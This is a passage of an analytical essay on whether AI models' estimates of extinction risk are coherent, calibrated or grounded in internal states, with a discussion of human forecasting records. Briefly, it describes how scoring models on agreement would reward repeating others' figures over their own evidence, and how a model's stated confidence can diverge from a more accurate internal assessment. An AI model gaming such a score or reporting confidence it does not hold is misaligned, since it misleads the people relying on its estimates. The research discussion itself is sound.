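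In their consistency experiments, Paleka and colleagues also found that OpenAI's o1-mini broke the conditional probability rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), in 41% of the groups built from platform questions and 66% of those built from news.

Conditional forecasts have to be consistent with the unconditional one, because the probability of a catastrophe is the average of its probabilities in different scenarios, weighted by how likely each scenario is. In the institute's 2026 survey of experts, the median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 2%, which falls between the 1% for slow AI progress and the 5% for rapid progress, as it should. The same test applies to AIRO's models. Their forecasts for 2030 rise by a factor of 1.42 if AI capabilities turn out high, so each model's forecast should be lower than its unconditional one for at least some lower levels of capability.

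A coherent conditional forecast may still be a poor guide to policy, because regulators need to know the effect of a decision, which the forecast may not measure. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that regulators act when AI forecasters with access to a company's code and research notes report a high probability of disaster. One of his examples is the probability of a biodisaster over the next one to twelve months, given deployment. If companies deploy only the systems that pass their safety tests, disaster could be less likely given deployment than given no deployment, even if deploying any system adds to the danger.

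According to Astral Codex Ten, specialists at the institute think a model could approach this causal question by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing those that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for a model. The institute is using Freeciv to test such forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved position in this strategy game, change one decision and play on repeatedly. Nobody can do this with the real world, so success in the game would be only indirect evidence that a model can forecast AI disasters well.

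### Coherent estimates can all be wrong

A model that gives 0% to every catastrophe and 100% to survival passes all the tests in this section. So does a model that gives extinction a probability of 0.6% by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, or one that gives 5.5%, 29% and 65% for the same years. The rules of probability provide no basis for choosing between these models.

Removing an inconsistency doesn't necessarily make a forecast better either. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that restores consistency makes both 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it wrong.

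The overall results varied as well:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in nesting violations |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to reconcile forecasts using their reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest change that restores consistency | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Logistic recalibration | +1.7% | +5% |

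The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. The trained model was the most accurate because it could read the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, its improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Paleka and colleagues had earlier replaced GPT-4o mini's forecasts with the prices their imaginary trader would choose. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

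The last row of the table shows that recalibration can make coherent estimates incoherent. The correction fitted earlier to Claude Opus 4.5 turns 10% into 21% and 90% into 68%. If it were applied separately to a 10% estimate for extinction and a 90% estimate for survival, the corrected estimates would add up to 89% instead of 100%.

Training a model to be coherent about extinction is also difficult because extinction questions have no recorded outcomes. Yuan and colleagues trained their model to reduce its Brier score, its coherence violations and its distance from the original forecasts, but only the last two applied to related questions without recorded outcomes. Training directly on extinction questions would therefore teach a model to restate its original estimates more coherently. It might still benefit from habits it learned on questions with outcomes, but that would need separate evidence.

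### Rewarding agreement

When there is no outcome to score against, researchers can also score forecasters on how well they predict what others will say, as in the reciprocal scoring described earlier. The argument for this is that if the others are skilled, want to be right and cannot communicate, the best guess at their answer is one's own best estimate of the truth.

Language models can make an easier guess by repeating the survey medians, which are in their training text. Suppose a model has evidence that would justify 1% but expects the other models to say 10%. If its penalty is the squared distance from their median, it expects a penalty of 0.0081 for answering 1% and none for answering 10%. A developer who trained on this score would teach the model to ignore its own evidence.

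Models may already rely on published opinion. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Scoring models by agreement would also count the closer agreement among newer models as an improvement, whatever its cause.

The human evidence is also hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best predictors of others' views in the 2022 tournament gave low estimates. It also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons, which suggests that a general outlook influenced all their answers. If so, members of a group could agree closely about several risks because they are similarly cautious or relaxed, and a model rewarded for predicting their estimates would learn their temperament along with whatever they know.

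A developer could make copying harder by giving the model and a panel of skilled forecasters the same new evidence, and scoring the model's estimates against the panel's revised ones before anyone publishes them. The model would have to predict how informed people respond to evidence. It would still get a perfect score for predicting a mistake that the whole panel made.

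## Whether the number reflects anything inside the model

A model could state a 10% risk of extinction because its training text contains that figure, or because its internal computation combines information about AI, governments and past disasters. The written answer would look the same either way, so researchers compare stated probabilities with other measurements of the same model. These are the probabilities it assigns to the words it might write, how often it gives each answer over repeated runs, and the output of probes trained on its activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output). The experiments below all used questions with known answers, so their results apply to extinction only indirectly.

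### Token probabilities, repeated answers and probes

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. If a researcher asks whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and allows only "Yes" or "No", the probability of "Yes" as the next token is a kind of estimate, although it doesn't appear in the model's written output.

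The researcher can also ask the question a hundred times and count the answers. For one-word answers, the share of "Yes" approaches the token probability, provided the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that users can change this by setting the temperature. If a model answers "Yes" 10% of the time and "No" 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, it would answer "Yes" about 1% of the time at 0.5 and 25% of the time at 2, even though the temperature is unrelated to the risk of extinction. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 is the least arbitrary choice, because developers typically train models at that value.

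Neither reading has to match the probability the model states. A forecaster who gives an event a 40% chance, but may answer only yes or no, should say "no" every time, so the frequency of "yes" would be zero. Agreement between repeated answers shows how settled an answer is rather than the probability of the event.

To build a probe, researchers record a model's activations while it answers questions with known outcomes. Then, leaving the model unchanged, they fit a small classifier to predict from the activations whether each answer is right. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so a successful probe does not show that the information affects what the model writes.

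| Reading | What it measures | Why it can differ from the stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the model is to write "Yes" next | Synonyms and hedges such as "unlikely" take a share |
| Frequency over runs | How often the model repeats an answer | It depends on temperature, and a consistent mistake looks like certainty |
| Probe | Information in the activations that predicts outcomes | The classifier learns from outcomes, and the model may not use what it finds |

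Anyone can ask a model the same question repeatedly, but token probabilities are unavailable for most commercial models, and probes need access to a model's activations. Most of this research therefore uses open models, which are smaller than the models that produced AIRO's forecasts.

### What post-training changes

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and measured the probability of the token "True". They found that models can to some degree predict which questions they will answer correctly. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite several studies, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, that found good calibration in base models, which only predict text, and worse calibration after post-training, the further training that turns them into assistants.

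Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the token probabilities of six open models on exam questions before and after post-training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but expected calibration error rose by 0.13, and the chat format added almost 0.03 more. For Qwen3 30B, the error rose from 0.04 to 0.14.

A model that knew enough could be certain of every answer on an exam, but much of the uncertainty in a forecast would remain whatever the model knew. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested models on this kind of uncertainty using American census records. They gave 17 models ten facts about a person, such as age and place of birth, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. People who share all ten facts can have different incomes, so the best possible answer is usually a probability well away from 0%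 and 100%.

Base models gave token probabilities that clustered around 50%, while post-trained models often gave values near 0% or 100%. Post-training left Llama 3 70B equally good at ranking people by likely income, but shifted its probabilities from underconfident by 7 points on average to overconfident by 22.

Post-trained models were better calibrated on the census task when asked to write a number. For GPT-4o mini, the calibration error fell from 0.24 with token probabilities to 0.05 with stated ones, though discrimination was slightly worse. On exam questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the reverse: all six post-trained models had larger errors when they stated a percentage than when the researchers read the probability of "True". Extinction resembles the census task more closely, because nobody could deduce the outcome from the available facts. That is a modest reason to prefer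 a stated number to a yes-or-no token probability, though the comparison is limited because human extinction is a far rarer event than earning $50,000.

Models' stated confidence and token probabilities are both higher for answers that appear to be their own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an answer from the user's message to the model's own reply, the token probability of "True" rose by 16 points on average. The evidence for the answer hadn't changed, so the token probability doesn't measure that evidence alone.

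Developers can also train a model to state calibrated numbers, but this may not tie the numbers more closely to the model's knowledge. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a method that rewards calibrated confidence. Its calibration error fell, but its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better than before. On a harder set of maths problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Training had mostly changed how often the model stated each of a few common confidence values.

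### A probe on real forecasts

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared probes with stated confidence on forecasting questions. They worked at Eternis, which built the main forecasting model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, and at Goodfire, whose AI research platform ran the experiments with human feedback. Eternis-Forecaster 8B is a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training in forecasting. It answered questions from the public OpenForesight dataset, such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing. The prompt usually included five news articles, and the model wrote its reasoning, a short answer and the probability that the answer was right.

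The researchers trained their probe on one answer to each of about 52,000 questions. The probe used the way activations in layer 21 of 36 varied together over the prompt and the reasoning. The main test had 302 other questions, with ten answers to each. Later tests used sports questions and questions from Al Jazeera, as well as two general-purpose models from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, each with its own probe.

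| Test | ECE of probe | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, main test | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Same model, sports questions | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Same model, Al Jazeera questions | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 |

In the main test, the model's stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above it. Answers it put at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe's estimates stayed close to the observed frequencies throughout.

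However, the probe was only about as good as stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. With either method, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one about 76% of the time. The probe had been trained on tens of thousands of outcomes, while the stated confidence was used uncorrected. A recalibration formula fitted to the same outcomes might have removed most of the difference in calibration. In a separate test on maths problems, Sarfati and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence of a model trained to express it well, and its error was 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe. The main result is therefore weak evidence that the model contains information missing from its stated confidence.

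The two GLM models provide better evidence. Their probes separated right answers from wrong ones in 77% and 78% of comparisons, against 67% and 69% for stated confidence, and recalibration can't create such an advantage. In some cases, the reasoning already contained a draft answer or a probability, which could have distorted the comparison. Without these cases, GLM-4.5-Air's probe led by 11 points (95% interval 7 to 15). For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 answers remained, and the probe's 5.5-point lead could be due to chance.

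The main test is also limited because its 3,020 answers come from only 302 questions. In addition, the researchers tried every combination of layer, three probe types and seven reading points, 756 in all. They appear to have chosen the best one using the same test questions, which would inflate its score.

The probe's errors are large compared with the risk of extinction. If a model answers "no" to extinction by 2100 and the probe gives that answer a 97% chance of being right, the implied risk is 3%, but the probe's average calibration error on the Al Jazeera questions was 14 percentage points.

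### How the written number arises

A model's written reasoning can be misleading about the source of its number. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompt one at a time, and the stated probability moved by more than 5 points in 460 of 1,303 removals. In 107 of those 460 cases, the reasoning changed no more than it does between ordinary repeated runs, so readers could not have told from it that the missing article mattered. The output of a similar probe still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of the 107 cases.

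Much of the forecast also seems to exist before the reasoning starts. The researchers made a larger version of the forecaster answer without reasoning. On 67% of the main test questions, its answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning, and its confidence was nearly the same. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. This fits Kauk's finding that longer reasoning hardly changes estimates of extinction risk.

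In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) traced a model's stated confidence to its activations at the line break right after its answer, before it had read the request to rate its confidence. They mainly studied Google DeepMind's open model Gemma 3 27B, which answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence.

When researchers replaced some of a model's activations with ones from a question it had answered with high confidence, its stated confidence rose, although the question and answer had not changed. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered it. Blocking the model's access to the question and answer while it wrote the rating made little difference, so it had apparently assessed its answer already and stored the result. The token probabilities of the answer explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence,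 while the stored activations explained 38%, so the rating reflected more than those probabilities.

These interventions only partly controlled the rating, and other routes probably contribute to it. Still, they are good evidence that stated confidence can reflect an internal state. It is less clear whether it reflects the best one available. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that Miao and Ungar found one direction in a model's activations that tracks whether answers are right and another, unrelated direction that tracks the confidence the model states. If so, a model's stated number can come from one internal assessment even when the model has a more accurate one.

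It is also unclear how this mechanism would apply to extinction. In the trivia experiments, the model gave an answer and then rated it. When a model gives a 10% risk of extinction, the probability is the answer. A stored assessment might then concern how well "10%" fits the question, and a figure that appears often in print could fit very well.

### The case for repetition and the case for more

Finding an internal state that corresponds to a model's answer of 10% would not show that the model had estimated the risk, because a probe could also find a memorised survey result. Researchers would need to test whether the state depends on facts about the danger or on what people have said about it.

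Kauk favours the explanation that the models are repeating existing estimates, which would account for both the narrow spread of their answers and their references to surveys and experts. The experiments with missing articles suggest that models may rely on such sources even in answers that don't mention them. Developers also influence the answers. Kauk cites work by Santurkar and colleagues showing that the opinions models express depend on how developers trained them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a possible mechanism called preference collapse, in which training on human preferences makes a model concentrate its probability on one answer even when others are reasonable.

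But the researchers' median is half the models', so the models are not simply reciting it. More expensive models also give higher estimates, and longer reasoning raises the top of the models' stated range, neither of which follows from plain averaging. Kauk adds that models have some knowledge of themselves. They can predict which questions they will get right, describe tendencies they acquired in training, predict their own behaviour in simple tasks better than other models can, and sometimes detect changes to their internal states. If more capable models better understand what AI can do, their higher estimates might partly reflect that understanding.

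This second case is weaker. Expensive models may give higher estimates because they have memorised more of the writing on AI risk, or because their developers train them to take the subject more seriously. Self-knowledge also covers only a small part of the question, since even a model with perfect knowledge of its own abilities would have to estimate how capable its successors will be and how governments will respond. Kauk himself notes that models' introspection is unreliable. Repetition explains the typical level of the answers well enough, but the link with price remains unexplained.

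### Tests that could separate them

The most direct test would be to withhold published estimates from training, which Kauk proposes for future work. A developer would train two copies of a model on the same text, but remove surveys, interviews and forum posts that give probabilities of catastrophe from one copy's text. The arguments about AI risk would have to stay in. If the copy trained without the estimates still answered about 10%, it could not be copying the figure, though it might infer from the tone of the arguments how worried their writers were.

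A version that needs less compute would start with an existing open model and train it further on invented reports of a survey with a median of 40%. A large rise in the model's estimate would show that it copies such figures easily, but would not prove that the original 10% arose the same way.

Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would help show where the agreement comes from. A base model continues documents, so the prompt could be a survey form with the last answer left blank. If the middle 90% of its completions ran from 0% to 70%, as the middle 90% of the researchers' answers did, while the assistant built from it stayed near 10%, post-training would have caused the narrow range. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues and Cruz and colleagues made this comparison on exam questions and census records and found the large effects described above, but neither group asked about extinction.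 The results from Cruz and colleagues also suggest caution in treating the base model's answers as more honest, because they may be spread out only through underconfidence.

Researchers can test whether models are repeating published estimates, without training anything, by asking about similar risks that have no well-known estimates. For example, they could ask whether AI will kill more than 17% of humanity by 2083, or whether a plant disease will destroy half of the world's wheat in a single year by then. If many models agreed closely about extinction but differed tenfold about wheat, shared published figures would be a likely reason for the agreement. If they agreed equally well about both, similarities in their training and in how they answer would be a better explanation. Researchers can also vary the threshold. A model's estimate for 17% of humanity should be no higher than its estimate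 for 10%, and if its estimate jumps to a well-known figure whenever the question uses a well-known threshold, it has probably copied that figure.

Researchers could also adapt the method of changing the evidence by adding an invented survey of experts to one group of prompts and an invented technical result, such as a reliable way to detect deception by AI systems, to another. If a model's estimate moved ten points for the survey and one point for the result, it would depend mainly on expert opinion. This would not necessarily be a mistake, since surveys are evidence too, but the estimate would add little to the surveys themselves.

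### Whether models have degrees of belief

Some philosophers doubt that language models have credences, or degrees of confidence in propositions, that their stated probabilities could reflect. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They think it is plausible that models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive, and they argue that current methods may not measure credences even if they exist.

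The argument for the first claim relies on the researchers' own aims. Many want models to be honest about their internal states, and they recognise that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. They would have no reason to worry about this if they only wanted a useful number.

The second claim depends on what a credence is. Economists often treat credences as a convenient summary of consistent choices, but Keeling and Street argue that researchers on language models mean a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour and could exist in a computer as well as a brain. They give little weight to a model's own reports, because developers train models to imitate human language. A better argument would be that credences are the best explanation of some ability, such as navigating a simulated building, but statistical patterns in text might explain the same ability.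 Probes can predict from a model's activations whether statements are true, so the activations contain information about truth. This information need not be a belief, however, because desires that happened to correlate with the truth would pass the same test.

In their third claim, Keeling and Street object to each of the readings described earlier. A single stated number is one random draw from several the model could have written. Repeated draws avoid this problem, but they see no established mechanism that would make the distribution of those draws match a credence. They say token probabilities need a rule for converting probabilities of words into confidence in a proposition, and they find none that works.

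Suppose a model is asked whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the next token is "No" with probability 60%, "Unlikely" with 30%, "Yes" with 2%, and something irrelevant with 8%. Taking the probability of "Yes" gives an estimate of 2%. Dividing it by the total for "Yes" and "No" gives 3.2%. But "Unlikely" is also a valid answer, so leaving it out seems arbitrary. If "Unlikely" is counted as a 19.8% chance, the average probability people take the word to mean, and only the irrelevant tokens are left out, the estimate is 8.6%. The same output can therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of about four, and nothing in the model determines which conversion is right. Rewording the question also changes the token probabilities.

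The changes in a model's estimates when a question is reworded may not show that the model has no degrees of belief. People's estimates of extinction risk also change enormously with the wording of the question, yet few philosophers conclude that people have no degrees of belief. Perhaps people lack precise degrees of belief about extinction, and the same could be true of models.

Kumaran and colleagues partly address the complaint about missing mechanisms. They found an internal signal that forms before the model reads the request for a rating, and changing the signal changed the rating. But they tested its effect on only one kind of report. A credence should also influence other behaviour, such as what a model recommends or which risks it takes.

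This disagreement is part of a wider one about whether models have minds. Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, distinguish inflationists, who accept at least some claims that models have mental states, from deflationists, who are more sceptical and often warn that such claims lead to misplaced trust. They criticise arguments that try to debunk these claims. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues, more radically, that a model's words have no meaning because the model lacks the necessary intentions. It rejects the reply that deference to human speakers could replace those intentions. On this view, a model that outputs "10%" has not asserted anything about extinction. Yet the paper accepts that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from such outputs, as they learn about the weather from a barometer.

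People trust a barometer because its readings have matched the weather many times, even though it has no beliefs about rain. Keeling and Street likewise accept that calibrated numbers are enough for someone who only needs calibration. No such record exists for extinction, so anyone who relies on a model's 10% estimate has to say more about how the model produces it. An internal state that changes sensibly with the evidence would be a good reason to take the number seriously, whether or not philosophers call that state a belief.

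## Whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to extinction

People who trust a model's extinction estimate often do so because it forecasts other things well. AI systems now roughly match superforecasters on questions that resolve within months, so their estimates of extinction risk seem to deserve more weight than most people's. The Forecasting Research Institute argues similarly, citing its benchmark of ordinary questions as validation for AIRO.

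The argument that skill on ordinary questions carries over to extinction depends on forecasters having evidence of similar quality for both. Forecasters can use polls and past results to predict an election, but they have mostly arguments and other people's estimates to go on for extinction. The argument also depends on the same methods working for both, and on errors not growing much as the deadline gets further away or the event gets less familiar.

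The assumption about methods looks especially doubtful for language models. According to de Neufville, their main advantage over people is speed, which lets them ground almost every part of a forecast in historical frequencies and detailed analysis. One system read Amharic election results to answer a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters to predict the Pope's travels. Speed would help much less with extinction, which has no historical frequency to look up and no comparable sources to follow.

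### The case against

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability estimate. She can point to how often similar events happened, derive the probability from a trusted model of the world, or ask people to trust her judgement because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction from AI.

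Narayanan and Kapoor treat similarity to past events as a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one, and a car insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar. For political events, it is much less clear which past events count as similar. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI far less similar to past events than any of these examples.

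Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids, because people can model them. Researchers can estimate how often large impacts occur from thousands of observed small ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. The unknowns in AI risk are technological progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable model for them. Participants in the 2022 tournament also had to explain their forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that the explanations were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

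Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a good record on other questions is no reason to trust a forecaster's probability of extinction. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, the record would give us no reason to believe it. The paper attributes superforecasters' calibration to short deadlines, a history of similar events and regular feedback, all of which are missing for extinction. It contrasts p(doom) with the early estimates of how deadly COVID was. Epidemiologists had models connecting hospital admissions to deaths, and could check the models against the deaths that followed. There is no such model for estimating the probability of extinction from a laboratory test in which an AI system deceives its users.

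They agree with their opponents that forecasting skill can carry over from some questions to others, but disagree about how far. In the preface to the October 2026 reissue, they say that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI. They also accept that someone who has predicted some AI milestones well will probably predict others well.

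### The case for

One defence of such forecasts is that decisions need some estimate. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that speakers at congressional hearings on AI tend to assume the risk is big enough to matter but rarely say what probability they start from. He would like to track such estimates over decades, as economists have tracked expected inflation since the 1960s.

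The Cosmos Institute replies that governments prepare for pandemics without a headline probability for the next one. They can fund several approaches, start with cheap and reversible measures, and set thresholds for observable harm. That is true, but governments still have to choose how much to spend. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, which is hard to justify without a rough idea of how likely one is.

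Explicit numbers can also make disagreements easier to examine. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus responds to Narayanan and Kapoor by imagining two people, a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, the sceptic would move to one in a thousand and the worried person only to 10.2%. The sceptic would update more because he had given such an attack a 1% chance, while the worried person had given it 80%.

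The sceptic's numbers contain a mistake. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance that it causes extinction, already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the total the sceptic started with. In a way this helps the argument, because nobody could have found the error if the sceptic had just called the risk negligible. But it also shows how easily someone who works with probabilities for a living can get very small ones wrong.

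Finding a disagreement doesn't necessarily resolve it. Karger describes a later project with 22 people in two groups. One group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the other put it at 0.1%. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, but the groups hardly converged. The project also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. The best question would narrow the gap of about 25 percentage points by only about one point in expectation.

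The forecasts showed that much of the groups' disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. They also gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of disasters within the next thousand years, which included the loss of half the population.

Some replies to Narayanan and Kapoor concern their logic. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian probability, in which a probability can express a degree of belief about a one-off event. This misses their point, since they accept that people can give probabilities to unique events and object only that these particular estimates are unreliable. Aryeh Englander's comment at AI Snake Oil is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting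 AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and Englander asks how they can be confident about that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably.

### What the 2022 tournament found

The remaining defence is that tested forecasters do better than people relying on untested intuition. The Metaculus post cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. Metaculus forecasters gave the invasion a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and a 70% chance on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. A single example chosen after the event is weak evidence, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides better evidence.

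The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. The participants had some skill, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend formula.

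On AI, the participants were too cautious. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
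| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved, so the real ratio may be closer to that for a single outcome, which ranges from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Raising the climate forecasts to correct for the errors on the AI questions would have made them less accurate.

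Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in this tournament were almost equally accurate, but superforecasters did worse than experts on AI. These results undercut Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 argument that trained forecasters outperform domain experts, and that anyone who gives these estimates any weight should therefore prefer the superforecasters'.

The institute also tested whether forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions correlated with their views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant. Skill may still carry over to extinction questions without producing a correlation. If less accurate forecasters were as likely to overstate extinction risk as to understate it, their median would match that of the accurate forecasters even though their individual estimates were worse. But the forecasters' record on the resolved questions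 gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates to the experts' higher ones, or the reverse.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts from the past 18 months with what happened. The comparison includes his own forecasts for the institute's expert panel, which were mostly higher than other people's.

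| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
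| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Problems in about 2054. AI apparently solved one in September 2026, though full validation could take years. Todd finds that only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and by a small margin.

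AI forecasters made this mistake too. The 5% forecast for 2026 that Astral Codex Ten criticises came from them as well as from people. There is much less evidence about AI forecasters than about people, but the error would not be surprising, because these systems read what human forecasters write.

One explanation is that forecasters learn habits on short-term questions that fail on longer-term ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* (2023) gives the example of "things will change more slowly than you think", which is good advice about next month but possibly bad about the next decade. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects mistaken forecasts that a steady trend would flatten. They covered birth rates, solar power and, in early 2026, the length of tasks AI can complete. Todd describes making a similar mistake. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he wasn't sure it would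 last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts see no problem to explain. Even a calibrated forecaster will sometimes be surprised, and many of these surprises share a cause. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, also found no overall bias in either direction when it pooled all the questions from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress.

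Forecasts about the effects of AI have done better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Some forecasts have predicted too much change. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton now calls his 2016 forecast, that computers would replace radiologists within five years, "way early". Computers learned to read scans, but hospitals did more readings because they became cheaper. Hinton had also based his view of the profession on one former student, who read scans all day and never talked to patients. Catastrophe would be an effect of AI in the world, so a forecaster who underestimates progress on benchmarks does not necessarily underestimate the probability of catastrophe.

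### How accuracy changes with the deadline

Little evidence exists on whether forecasts get worse as deadlines get longer, and it covers only a few years. Open Philanthropy found no strong evidence that the Metaculus forecasts were less accurate about two years out than less than a year out. This offers limited reassurance, because the forecasts only narrowly beat chance at both ranges, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

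The 2022 tournament tested forecasts over a slightly longer period. Participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and the scored questions resolved by mid-2025, so the longest deadlines were about three years away. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and will allow the first comparison of the same people's accuracy on short-term and eight-year questions. A forecast made today for 2100 has a deadline 74 years away.

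Some errors grow with time even if the forecaster's judgement doesn't get worse. Suppose she expects a capability to double every year, and it doubles every six months. After one year, the true level is twice her forecast, and after five years it is 32 times as high. Errors on benchmark scores stop growing once AI scores 100%, so questions about those scores are a poor test of this problem.

A long-range forecast can also go wrong when its main ideas are right. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used the growth of computing power to estimate when AI would reach human level. Her assumption that more computing power would drive progress has held up very well, but the essay considers her central estimate, the 2050s, about twenty years too late. For now, that date can be compared only with current expectations, which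 could also be wrong.

### From faster progress to AI risk

If forecasters expect AI to develop too slowly, their risk estimates for a given date may be too low, because less of the dangerous period falls before the deadline. If slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, the expert panel's 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 (1% if slow, 5% if rapid) implies a one-in-four chance of rapid progress:

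0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%

Raising the panel's probability of rapid progress to 75% gives a risk of 4%, and raising it to 100% gives 5%. If the panel's conditional estimates are right, correcting its views on the speed of progress can multiply the risk by at most 2.5.

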